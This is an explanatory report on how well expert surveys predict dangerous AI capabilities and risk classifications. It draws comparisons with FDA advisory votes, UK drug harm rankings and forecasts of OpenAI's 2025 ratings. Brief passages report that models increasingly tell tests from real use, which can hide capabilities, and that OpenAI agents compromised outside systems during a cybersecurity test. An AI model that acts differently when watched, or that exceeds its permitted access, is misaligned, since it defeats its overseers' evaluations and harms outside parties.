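# How reliable expert surveys are on dangerous AI capabilities and risk classifications

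## What expert surveys claim and how they can be checked

An expert survey is any procedure that collects specialists' judgements on set questions. In AI safety, the questions are mostly about whether a system could help someone build a weapon, when a future system might be able to, and which risk category a system belongs in. AI companies put such questions to outside biologists and to their own engineers, and governments put them to panels. The largest panel exercise is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

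People turn to experts on dangerous AI capabilities because measurement tends to come late, and nobody can run a trial of a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Expert surveys can inform decisions in the meantime, and people can test how reliable they are.

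### Dangerous capabilities and risk classifications

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A system can have such a capability even if nobody has noticed it. A risk classification is a formal decision to place an AI system in a risk category that triggers duties or safeguards. It exists only once a formal reviewer has made it. A formal reviewer is a regulator, a company's safety officer or an outside evaluator whose decision sets or officially checks the category.

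Three schemes matter most. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sorts its models into two levels of concern, High and Critical, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a company's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. The European Union's AI Act has a high-risk category that depends heavily on what a system is for. For example, software that scores people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry.

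The wording of these thresholds leaves much to judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. These decisions therefore rely partly on expert opinion.

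Reviewers often assess whether they can rule out a dangerous capability, meaning show with enough confidence that a system lacks it, without ever establishing that the system has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, citing its own tests and expert assessments. In *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, after more testing, the company classified Astra as Critical, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In mid-August, a specialist could have answered "I don't know" when asked whether Astra had Critical capabilities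 and a firm "no" when asked whether OpenAI could rule them out.

### Four kinds of survey

In the simplest design, a single poll, organisers ask a group of specialists the same questions once, and the specialists answer without seeing each other's replies. A yes-or-no question yields a majority, while a question about a date or a quantity yields a median, the answer with half the respondents above it and half below. Readers easily mistake a majority for a probability. Suppose ten virologists each believe there is a 60% chance that a model will pass some test. If the form allows only yes or no, all ten tick yes, and the published result is unanimous even though each of them put the chance at only 60%. Results also depend on who replies, and specialists who worry about a danger may be more likely than their colleagues to respond to a poll about it.

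In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s, partly to keep panels from deferring to their most senior or most talkative member. The result is usually a median with a range around it, and the range tends to narrow by the last round. It may narrow because someone made a good argument or because people dislike being outliers, and the final numbers look the same either way.

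In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for many events, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened, and the organisers score them afterwards. Specialists often compete alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Scoring makes this design attractive, but it requires questions whose answers an outsider can verify. "Will the company publish a High classification by December?" is much easier to verify than "Could this model help a novice grow a virus?"

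Companies also survey their own staff, for instance on whether a new model could do a junior colleague's job. They usually report how many of those asked said yes. Employees may have worked with a model for weeks before outsiders get access, and on some thresholds they are the obvious people to ask. For example, Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if, among other possibilities, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. But staff have a stake in the answer. Anthropic excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company when it picks outside reviewers for its risk reports, and its own employees could hardly meet that requirement.

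### Capability, harm and decision

The question "Is this model dangerous?" includes three separate questions: what the system can do, how much harm would follow, and what a formal reviewer will decide. Surveys often don't separate them, although each requires different expertise.

OpenAI's framework lists capabilities and harms in separate columns. In the biology row, the capability is meaningful help to a novice, and the harm is more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups. For the capability to lead to the harm, somebody must want to carry out an attack, obtain the materials, get past the model's safeguards and avoid the police. A virologist can judge the laboratory steps but may know no more than anyone else about how many people would try them.

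The decision also depends on institutions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to, and it considers that opinion alongside other evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models, in which case the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

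An expert can be right about the capability and wrong about the decision. For example, a biologist may have judged correctly in 2025 that a new model would give novices no real help. If the company's tests could not rule that help out, the company might still have applied stronger safeguards, and a forecast of "no new safeguards" would have failed. With Astra, an expert could have made the opposite mistake. Someone who foresaw the Critical classification might have concluded that OpenAI would shelve the model, but OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, then declared its safeguards good enough to release it.

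Rules also change while a forecast is open. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the outside research group GovAI, describes how the original version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not supply them. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its framework. (Hugging Face hosts AI models; OpenAI's agents had compromised outside systems during a cybersecurity test.) The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. A lawyer who correctly identified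 a credit-scoring tool as high-risk would therefore have been wrong to predict that its maker would face those duties by the end of 2026.

### Four ways to check a survey

The most direct check compares the experts' answers with a measured outcome. For example, researchers might ask biologists how much an AI system will help beginners with a laboratory task, then randomly assign beginners to use either the system or only ordinary tools. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift, meaning the improvement caused by access to the AI system. If the biologists predicted a doubling and the groups performed equally well, they were wrong about that task, with those participants and that model.

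Experts whose estimates exceed a test result may still be right about what a model can do outside the test. A volunteer following a protocol is very different from a determined attacker with months to work, so the test could overestimate or underestimate the risk. Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on those abilities, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

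Official decisions are easier to find than experiments, and they are usually dated and documented. Comparing a survey with a later decision shows how well the respondents predicted that decision, but not whether it was right. If the reviewer is cautious, alarmed experts will look accurate. The experts surveyed may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI's August announcement on Astra was based partly on expert assessments, so if a survey of those same experts had matched the classification, the match would have been partly due to their own input.

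Comparing surveys is an easy way to check whether an answer is stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), summarises polls of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues that show how unstable the answers can be. In the 2023 poll, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though many readers would take the two to be nearly the same event. Different framings of a single definition can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

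Changes between surveys are harder to interpret. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before, and the date for full automation of labour came forward by 48 years. Respondents may have been right to revise their forecasts after a year of rapid progress. But if a median moves 13 years in one year, it was a weak basis for long-range plans when it was published. Sarma and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These sources aren't fully independent, though, because forecasters read each other's work, and agreement between surveys can mean that everyone has seen the same evidence or made the same mistake.

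The remaining check is how accurately the respondents answered earlier questions whose answers are now known. A good record is a reason to take an expert's forecasts seriously, and it is the basis of performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who have been more accurate. But Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of advanced AI lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge how far to trust anyone's probabilities. Records from other fields are only partly useful. Someone who has predicted elections well for ten years has shown care with probabilities, but may not know what a language model adds to a virologist's work.

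### Calibration and the Brier score

Probability forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. One failed forecast proves very little, because an expert who gives an event a 70% chance has allowed for it not happening. Even ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration precisely. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, from five to nine of them will happen more than 90% of the time.

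The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

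| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Someone who always says 50% is exactly half a unit from the truth every time, whichever way things turn out. Half squared is 0.25, so the average is 0.25 on any set of questions. That makes 0.25 a handy benchmark: a forecaster who does worse would have done better to shrug. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure, so published scores need a look at the formula before anyone compares them.)

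Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes, as the top row of the table shows, and rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the events in a set of questions happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster who sorts the same events into 90% and 10% groups, and is calibrated in both, gets a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first (lower is better).

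Brier scores are least informative for rare events. If only one event in twenty occurs, a person who answers 5% to every question will average about 0.05, far below the 0.25 benchmark, even if they can't tell which events are more likely. The score also barely separates people who disagree about small risks. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this year at 1% and another puts it five times higher, at 5%, their scores for that question will be 0.0001 and 0.0025 if no catastrophe occurs.

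## Expert advice and official decisions on medicines and illegal drugs

Only a handful of formal AI risk classifications exist so far, too few to show how well experts anticipate them. Medicine and drug policy have much longer records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, has asked outside experts to vote on hundreds of cases before ruling on them. In Britain, specialists have scored heroin, cannabis, alcohol and other drugs for harm, and researchers have compared the scores with the legal classes. The FDA has usually followed its experts' advice, while the British classes are almost unrelated to the experts' scores.

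### How often the FDA follows its committees

An FDA advisory committee consists mostly of medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The FDA decides which products the committee reviews and writes the questions it answers. The members study the trial results, hear from the company and FDA staff, and discuss the case in public. They usually finish with a vote, for instance on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

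*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human-drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. It excluded meetings without a relevant vote, ties, votes that a later meeting superseded and a few cases that could not be classified, then compared the remaining 298 votes with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency had acted in line with 262 of them (88%). The rate hardly varied between new drugs (182 of 207), new uses for existing drugs (51 of 57) and safety measures such as label warnings (23 of 26).

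The overall rate hides a large effect of time. For new drugs, Daval and colleagues checked the outcome twice, once a year after each vote and again in November 2022:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The totals shrink because eight drugs went back to a committee for a second vote, and the later count excludes their first votes.) A favourable vote almost always led to eventual approval, which came a median of 74 days later. An unfavourable vote predicted the outcome much less reliably, since a third of those drugs eventually reached the market. They took a median of 700 days, by which time the companies may have had new evidence.

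The timing also helps to explain why studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices, and found that the FDA departed from the advice in 22% of cases. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that 62 of these decisions were stricter than the advice and 21 were more lenient. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA was more often lenient when it disagreed about new drugs, with 20 approvals after a vote against and only five refusals after a vote in favour.

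Zhang and colleagues followed each case for one year. The drugs in the later study show the same pattern at one year: 22 still lacked approval despite a favourable vote, and eight had won it despite an unfavourable one. Many of the FDA's apparent refusals were delays, since 29 of the 48 new products that Zhang and colleagues counted as blocked after a favourable vote later won approval. The years covered also affect the comparison between the studies. Almost half of the stricter decisions in Zhang and colleagues' data date from 2008 and 2009, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, and the later study starts in 2010.

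The two studies differ even more on safety votes. Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch in 13 of 27 cases, and in 12 of those the committee wanted a measure that the FDA had not put in place within a year. Daval and colleagues found a mismatch in only three of 26. Their longer follow-up probably explains part of the difference, since a new warning label can take more than a year to appear, but they also covered different years and products.

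### What the votes add to a guess

Within a year of the committees' votes, the FDA had approved 135 of the 215 new drugs in the Daval study, so guessing "approved" every time would have been right for 63% of them. The votes matched the outcome for 86%, which is considerably better. Over the longer period, the FDA approved 78% of the drugs and the votes were right for 88%, so they improved less on guessing.

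Brier scores, where lower is better, support the same conclusion. A forecaster who put the chance of approval within a year at 85% after a favourable vote and 12% after an unfavourable one would have scored about 0.12 on these drugs, while someone who said 63% for all of them would have scored 0.23. Both have the unfair advantage of knowing the averages beforehand, but the difference between their scores shows how much the vote contributes.

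The size of an advisory committee's majority also helps forecasters predict the FDA's decision. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the committee was divided. They found no such link with conflicts of interest on the committee, media coverage or what members of the public said at the meeting.

Specialised knowledge made no clear difference to how often advisers agreed with the FDA. The agency often adds temporary members to a committee for their expertise in a particular disease, and *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compares their votes with those of permanent members at 88 meetings. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The committees as a whole matched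 it 85% of the time. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the consultancy 3D Communications found 86% agreement for 2017 to 2022.

In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after unfavourable votes and rejected another product, SI-6603, after a favourable one. Seven votes are too few to prove a change. If the true rate had stayed at 16%, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9% of the time.

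The drop in the number of meetings is much harder to attribute to chance. The FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, compared with 38 the year before, according to National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026). No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). One of the first drugs considered that day was camizestrant, for breast cancer. The panel rejected it, but the FDA approved it anyway, according to Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca’s Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval*, and announced the decision on 4 September (FDA, 2026). An agreement rate from the 2010s may not apply to the FDA now, because its leadership and its use of committees have since changed.

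### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials of the same design early because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis suggested that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether this was good enough evidence that the drug worked.

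Ten of the 11 members voted against, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and several members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, told *The New York Times* that it might be the FDA's worst approval decision in memory. (Kesselheim is also a co-author of the Daval study, which relies on public records that anyone can check.)

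The FDA answered a different question from the one the committee had voted on. It used accelerated approval, which lets it accept an indirect sign of benefit while the company runs another trial. Here the sign was a reduction in amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers link to Alzheimer's disease. The committee had voted on whether the trials showed a benefit to patients, and had not been asked to vote on whether clearing plaques was a good enough substitute.

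Even a forecaster who allowed for the usual exceptions, and put the chance of approval within a year of an unfavourable vote at 12%, would have earned a poor Brier score of 0.77 on this case. The forecaster would have had no warning from the vote itself, because the majority was nearly as large as possible.

Aducanumab sold poorly. In 2022 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up trial. The withdrawal is consistent with the committee's view but doesn't prove it right, although many people thought it did. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness, and the trial that could have settled the matter never finished. The committee failed to predict the FDA's decision, and we still don't know whether it judged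 the drug correctly.

### Advising a reviewer is different from predicting one

Committee members vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug, not on whether it will. A member who thought the aducanumab trials were worthless, but knew that patient groups were desperate and that senior FDA staff liked the drug, could sensibly have voted no while expecting the FDA to approve it. Studies of how often the FDA and its committees agree score these votes as if they were predictions.

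The vote also influences the decision, as the expert assessments of Astra did at OpenAI. If a committee voted by tossing a coin and the agency always followed the committee's vote, the two would agree 100% of the time, but an outsider asked the day before the meeting to predict the agency's decision could do no better than chance.

The FDA and its advisers could agree often even if the FDA ignored the vote, because both read the same trial results and the advisers also read the FDA staff's assessment before voting. When a trial fails outright, both can see it. Daval and colleagues list three explanations for the high agreement: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may anticipate a decision it was going to make anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to get the answer it wants. Agreement of 88% is consistent with any of these, or with a mixture.

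Two decisions can also match for different reasons. In July 2026 an FDA committee voted against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because the company had not proved the therapy's benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In November the FDA rejected the therapy and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised the findings (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). A tally will count this as agreement, although the committee judged the strength of the data and the FDA decided that it could not trust them.

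Finally, the record covers only the cases that the FDA chose to refer. Of the 482 new drugs it approved from 2010 to 2021, only 114 had gone to a committee first, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* by RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation. The share referred fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. This selection could raise or lower the agreement rate. The FDA tends to refer difficult or controversial products, on which disagreement should be more common, but it can also avoid asking a committee when it expects an unwelcome answer. The 88% agreement rate on referred drugs is therefore weak evidence of how well the same experts would do on the rest.

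A proper test of prediction would ask specialists who are not on the committee to state a probability before it meets, using public documents, and would score their forecasts after the FDA decides. It would also compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as the average approval rate for that kind of drug. Researchers have run similar tests on courts and on the assessors of academic research. The FDA studies instead measure how often the agency's decision matches its own advisers' recommendation.

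### Ranking illegal drugs by harm

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971 sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C. Class A is supposed to contain the most harmful drugs and carries the heaviest penalties. Like AI risk classifications, the scheme attaches fixed consequences to each class. A government department decides which class a drug belongs in, and experts can only advise.

In *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs* (Nutt, King and colleagues, 2007), the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and three co-authors tested whether the classes match the harm. They split harm into nine parts. Three were physical (immediate harm, long-term harm and the dangers of injecting), three concerned dependence (pleasure, psychological dependence and physical dependence) and three were social (intoxication, other harm to society and health-care costs). Experts scored each drug on each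 part from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk), and the drug's overall score was the plain average of the nine.

Two groups used the form. The first were psychiatrists on a national register of addiction specialists. The researchers wrote to 77 of them about 14 substances, and 29 replied. The second group was broader and included doctors, chemists, pharmacologists, forensic scientists, epidemiologists, and people from the law and the police. Between eight and 16 of them attended each of four meetings, where they scored 20 substances in a modified Delphi study in which they argued face to face between rounds, paying particular attention to unusual scores.

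The two groups produced roughly similar scores and rankings for the 14 substances they had in common, even though the psychiatrists filled in a questionnaire without any discussion. This is good evidence that the answers didn't depend on one set of people or one meeting. It is weaker evidence that the answers were correct, because both groups used the same nine categories and drew on much the same medical literature, and the psychiatrists who replied may not have been typical.

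Neither the order of the drugs nor their grouping matched the law. Heroin and cocaine, both class A, came first and second. But three class A drugs were among the eight highest-scoring substances and three were among the eight lowest, including ecstasy, which came 18th out of 20. Alcohol came fifth and tobacco ninth, though the Act covers neither. The rank correlation between harm and legal class was only 0.26 in size, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). With 20 substances, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance.

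Nutt and colleagues also sketched a possible three-class system based on their scores, with alcohol and everything scoring above it in class A, cannabis and everything scoring below it in class C, and the rest in class B. Under those cut-offs, seven of the 14 substances that the Act then controlled would stay in their existing class. Ecstasy and LSD would drop from A to C, and barbiturates would rise from B to A.

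Nutt and colleagues admitted that the plain average used in their method can hide one very severe type of harm. Tobacco scored 2.9 out of 3 for long-term physical harm, more than heroin, but very little for immediate harm and nothing for injecting, so its average for physical harm was only 1.24. For *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), a new panel therefore gave the types of harm different weights. The panel consisted of members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a group of experts outside government, and two invited specialists. It met for one day and scored 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others.

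To set the weights, members compared how much the step from no harm to the harm of the worst drug mattered on different criteria. They judged this step to be 80% as important for deaths caused directly by a drug's toxicity as for deaths caused indirectly by drug use, such as through accidents or disease. After all 16 weights were rescaled to add up to 100, these two were 5.1 and 6.4. Economic cost had the largest weight, 12.8, followed by injury to others and crime. A drug's total was the weighted average of its scores.

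Alcohol had the highest harm score at 72, ahead of heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54. Most of alcohol's score came from harm to others, and most of the criteria for harm to others indirectly reflect how many people use a drug. The ranking therefore describes the burden on Britain more than the danger to an individual drinker. Still, alcohol's first place was fairly stable. Crack cocaine would have replaced it only if the weight on harm to users had risen from 46% to nearly 70%.

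The correlation between these scores and the legal classes was 0.04, or practically nothing.

Some of the experts' harm scores can be checked against other data. Nutt and colleagues compared the panel's scores for direct lethality with British death statistics for five drugs and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, depending on whether the death certificate also named other substances. For dependence, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with an American survey of users, also for five drugs. Lethality scores for 12 substances had a weaker correlation, 0.66, with laboratory-style safety ratios. Five drugs make a small sample, and experts who already know the statistics will naturally reproduce them. Still, the panel's scores matched the measured harms much more closely than they matched the drugs' legal classifications.

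No one can check the weights against data in this way, because how much a burglary matters compared with a case of liver disease is a matter of values. A minister can reject the panel's answer without disputing any fact. Supporters of the rankings accept that they are rough. *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (Medical Xpress, 2011) quotes two of them, Fischer and Kendall, who thought even flawed scales would bring a "quantum leap of progress" in drug policy.

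### The cannabis decision of 2008

Ministers could ignore Nutt's panels without explanation because the panels had no official standing. But the Act requires ministers to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's class, and the council's advice often decided the matter. Ketamine, for instance, was legal to possess when the 2007 panel scored it. The panel ranked it as more harmful than amphetamine, a class B drug, but the council recommended class C and the government accepted. In this case, the council's advice predicted the outcome better than the panel's harm scores did.

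Ministers can still reject the council's advice, as they did on cannabis. The government moved the drug from class B to class C in 2004, in line with the council's advice, and back to class B in 2009, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Rankings by Harm* (2011). Before the second move, ministers had asked the council to review the evidence again, partly because of worries about stronger strains and mental illness. In the council's 2008 report, most members concluded that cannabis should stay in class C. They thought that it probably contributed to psychotic illness, but that the effect was small and that cannabis was still less harmful than class B drugs.

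In May 2008 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, overruled them. She cited the spread of stronger cannabis and uncertainty about its long-term effects, and preferred to err on the side of caution. The change took effect in January 2009 and raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five.

The council and Smith used the same report. The council judged how harmful cannabis was compared with other drugs on the balance of the evidence. Smith gave more weight to risks that the evidence could not rule out, and to the message that a lower classification would send to the public. A minister can reasonably consider both, but a survey of pharmacologists' views on harm could not have captured them. Press reports would have helped a forecaster more than such a survey, because Gordon Brown, the prime minister, had made it fairly clear that he wanted cannabis back in class B.

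Nutt became the council's chair and kept criticising the government's approach in public. Ministers dismissed him from the council in 2009 after one of his critical articles, according to *Innovative approach to assessing drug harms has major impact on government policy*, a case study from the REF, the national assessment of British university research.

### When expert opinion is a good guide to the decision

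Experts and officials are most likely to agree when they answer the same question. At the FDA, that is usually whether the evidence shows that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A small change in the wording of the committee's question can mean that it no longer matches the FDA's. In 2019 a committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of another trial of selinexor, a drug for a blood cancer. The FDA approved it without waiting. The committee also voted to wait on pembrolizumab, an existing drug that its maker wanted to sell for a form of breast cancer. The FDA waited, then approved the new use when the results arrived. Both count as approvals against advice in a simple tally, although the FDA followed the committee's advice on pembrolizumab.

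Expert votes and official decisions must also rest on the same evidence to be comparable. Eight new drugs in the Daval study went back to a committee for a second vote. Six of them had lost the first vote, but all eight won the second, after the evidence had changed, and the FDA then approved them all. More often, the FDA approved a drug years after an unfavourable vote without asking the committee again, so nobody knows how its members would have judged the newer data. An old expert opinion can fail as a forecast just because the evidence has changed since.

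A formal role for advisers helps because officials must at least hear the advice, and often have to explain why they rejected it. Officials with other aims can still reject it, as the British council found. Their freedom to do so depends on the subject. Whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours is largely a scientific question, and officials who overrule specialists on it invite awkward questions from other specialists. Deciding whether cannabis belongs in the same class as amphetamine also involves policing, public attitudes and the next election, on which pharmacologists have no special authority.

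Outside experts who review a company's test results before it classifies an AI model are in much the same position as an FDA committee, as are experts on the EU's scientific panel on AI. Specialists polled about a model they have only read about are closer to Nutt's panels.

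## Forecasts of OpenAI's risk classifications in 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict how OpenAI would rate the risks of its own models by the end of 2025. Unlike the FDA's advisers, these respondents gave probabilities and had no part in the decisions, so their answers test much more directly whether outsiders can foresee a classification. The test is small, however, because only three questions about ratings produced results that could be scored. The respondents did worst on the question about biological and other weapons.

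### The respondents

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which AI Digest ran with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew. Some well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which did much better in mathematics and coding than earlier models, so people who answered after the announcement had more information than those who answered before it. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

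This was an expert survey only in a loose sense. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Of those, 80% had five years or less, so about one in seven of all respondents had more than five years. The background questions covered experience in AI and opinions about its future, and respondents did not need any knowledge of biology, weapons or computer security. A few had strong credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, who came third.

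The group also had unusual views. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Despite these worries, the group underestimated OpenAI's risk rating for biology.

The forecasters were good at predicting test scores. Their median forecast for the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Their forecast was slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (88% forecast, 81% actual), and much too low for Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion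 by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The range contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. They had even less data on risk ratings, which change in large steps when a company decides to change them.

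### Three scores

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and four areas of risk. The organisers asked about ratings "pre-mitigation", meaning before OpenAI added safeguards. For each area, respondents gave the probability that by 31 December 2025 OpenAI would report a higher rating than it had given o1-preview, a model from September 2024. Epoch AI reports the medians and outcomes, from which the Brier scores follow:

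| Area of risk | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

"Model autonomy" covered abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The three scores average about 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

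Three questions are too few to show much more than that. If the medians were exactly the right probabilities, the expected score would be 0.23, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have scored 0.26. If the three ratings were also independent, all of them would rise about 12% of the time, which is uncommon but not very surprising. They probably weren't independent, since rapid research progress at OpenAI would raise several ratings at once.

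Because the answer to every question was yes, higher probabilities always scored better. Someone who answered 90% to every question, whether it was about hacking or virology, would have scored 0.01. So the results can't show whether respondents could tell the likelier upgrades from the less likely ones, which is most of what a government or company would want from such forecasts.

The same questions appeared on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but very few people answered them. At one point, eight forecasters put the chance of a high rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at 25%, according to Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. At another, nine forecasters put it at 40%, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). Both groups also thought a high rating was less likely than not, though they are too small to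 be strong evidence.

### A change of rules in April

OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, less than three months after the survey closed. It now tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion from the framework, so forecasts about a persuasion rating could no longer be proved right or wrong. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning.

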